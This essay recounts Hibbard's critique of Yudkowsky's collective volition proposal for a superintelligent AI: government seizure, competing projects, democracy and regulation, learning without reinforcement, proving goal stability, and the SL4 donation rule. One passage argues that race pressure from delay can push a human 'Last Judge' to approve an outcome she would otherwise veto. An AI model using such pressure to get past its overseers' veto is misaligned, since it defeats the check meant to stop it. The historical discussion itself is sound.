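Hibbard thought the proposal neglected what other people would be doing in the meantime. He expected the government to seize the AI if the project succeeded. If the project instead failed safely, because the AI found that it could not compute a reliable collective volition and so did not create a superintelligence, he thought somebody else could still create one by another method. Since he thought the volitions would probably fail to converge, and Yudkowsky advised people to ignore politics, he expected the theory to have no real effect on the future.

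Delay is a serious problem for safeguards that rely on stopping. Yudkowsky wrote that until the AI was irrevocably in motion, one could always say no, and humanity would be no worse off than before. But he also warned that the Earth was currently due to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces, at an unknown date that kept getting closer as computers improved. If so, each refusal gives somebody else more time to build a disastrous AI. Suppose the chance of that is 5% each year, and each attempt at a safe AI takes four years. By the end of three attempts, the chance of disaster has reached 46%. A Last Judge who knew this might approve a future that she would otherwise reject. Yudkowsky recognized this pressure, and thought it might be better to continue despite accusations of gerrymandering than to let humanity perish.

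Hibbard favored regulation and, according to *SIAI critique*, had drafted an enforceable regulation for safe AI at the institute's request. But Yudkowsky had written in May 2003 that democracy had "known bugs" that would predictably kill people in a Singularity. By 2005 Hibbard thought that if the institute's followers went into politics to stop others from building AI, they would probably lose, because voters would gain so much from more intelligent systems. Voters might accept safety rules more readily than a ban, but the same benefits would give them a reason to resist rules that slowed AI down.

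He also asked what values would guide the AI while it was learning enough to extrapolate anyone's volition. He argued that human brains and natural selection both depend heavily on reinforcement, and that an AI without it would be much less efficient, perhaps impossibly so. In Wilson's description of the proposal, the AI would have to work out its goals before it started to affect the world, which partly answers his question. But Wilson also described it scanning the brains of everybody alive, which would be hard to do without affecting the world.

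Hibbard also objected to the institute's plan to prove mathematically that an AI's main goal would not change as the AI evolved. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But the programmers might still be able to prove the particular statement they need, and people have proved many programs correct. Gödel's work does create a difficulty if the AI has to trust a successor that reasons by the same rules, because a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

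### Paying to speculate

Yudkowsky required members to donate before arguing on SL4 about the results of collective volition, and he called the rule an experiment. He feared that people would enjoy the argument so much that they would neglect the technical problem, and he compared such arguments to holding a victory party before the battle. Past donations counted towards the fee, and members could discuss the technical side of Friendly AI for free.

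It is hard to tell whether the rule had any effect. Goertzel's SL4 message of August 2005 and Wilson's reply to Wallace there that November both discuss what collective volition might do, and neither mentions a donation. But both raised problems with the design, which the rule allowed anyone to do for free, so they don't show whether Yudkowsky enforced it. They do show that people were still debating the proposal about a year and a half after he published it. If the rule discouraged anyone from posting, we can't see the messages they didn't send. Yudkowsky had joked in his notice on the Foresight Institute's site about taking silence as consent. With a fee for some kinds of argument, silence on SL4 would have been even weaker evidence that people agreed with him.
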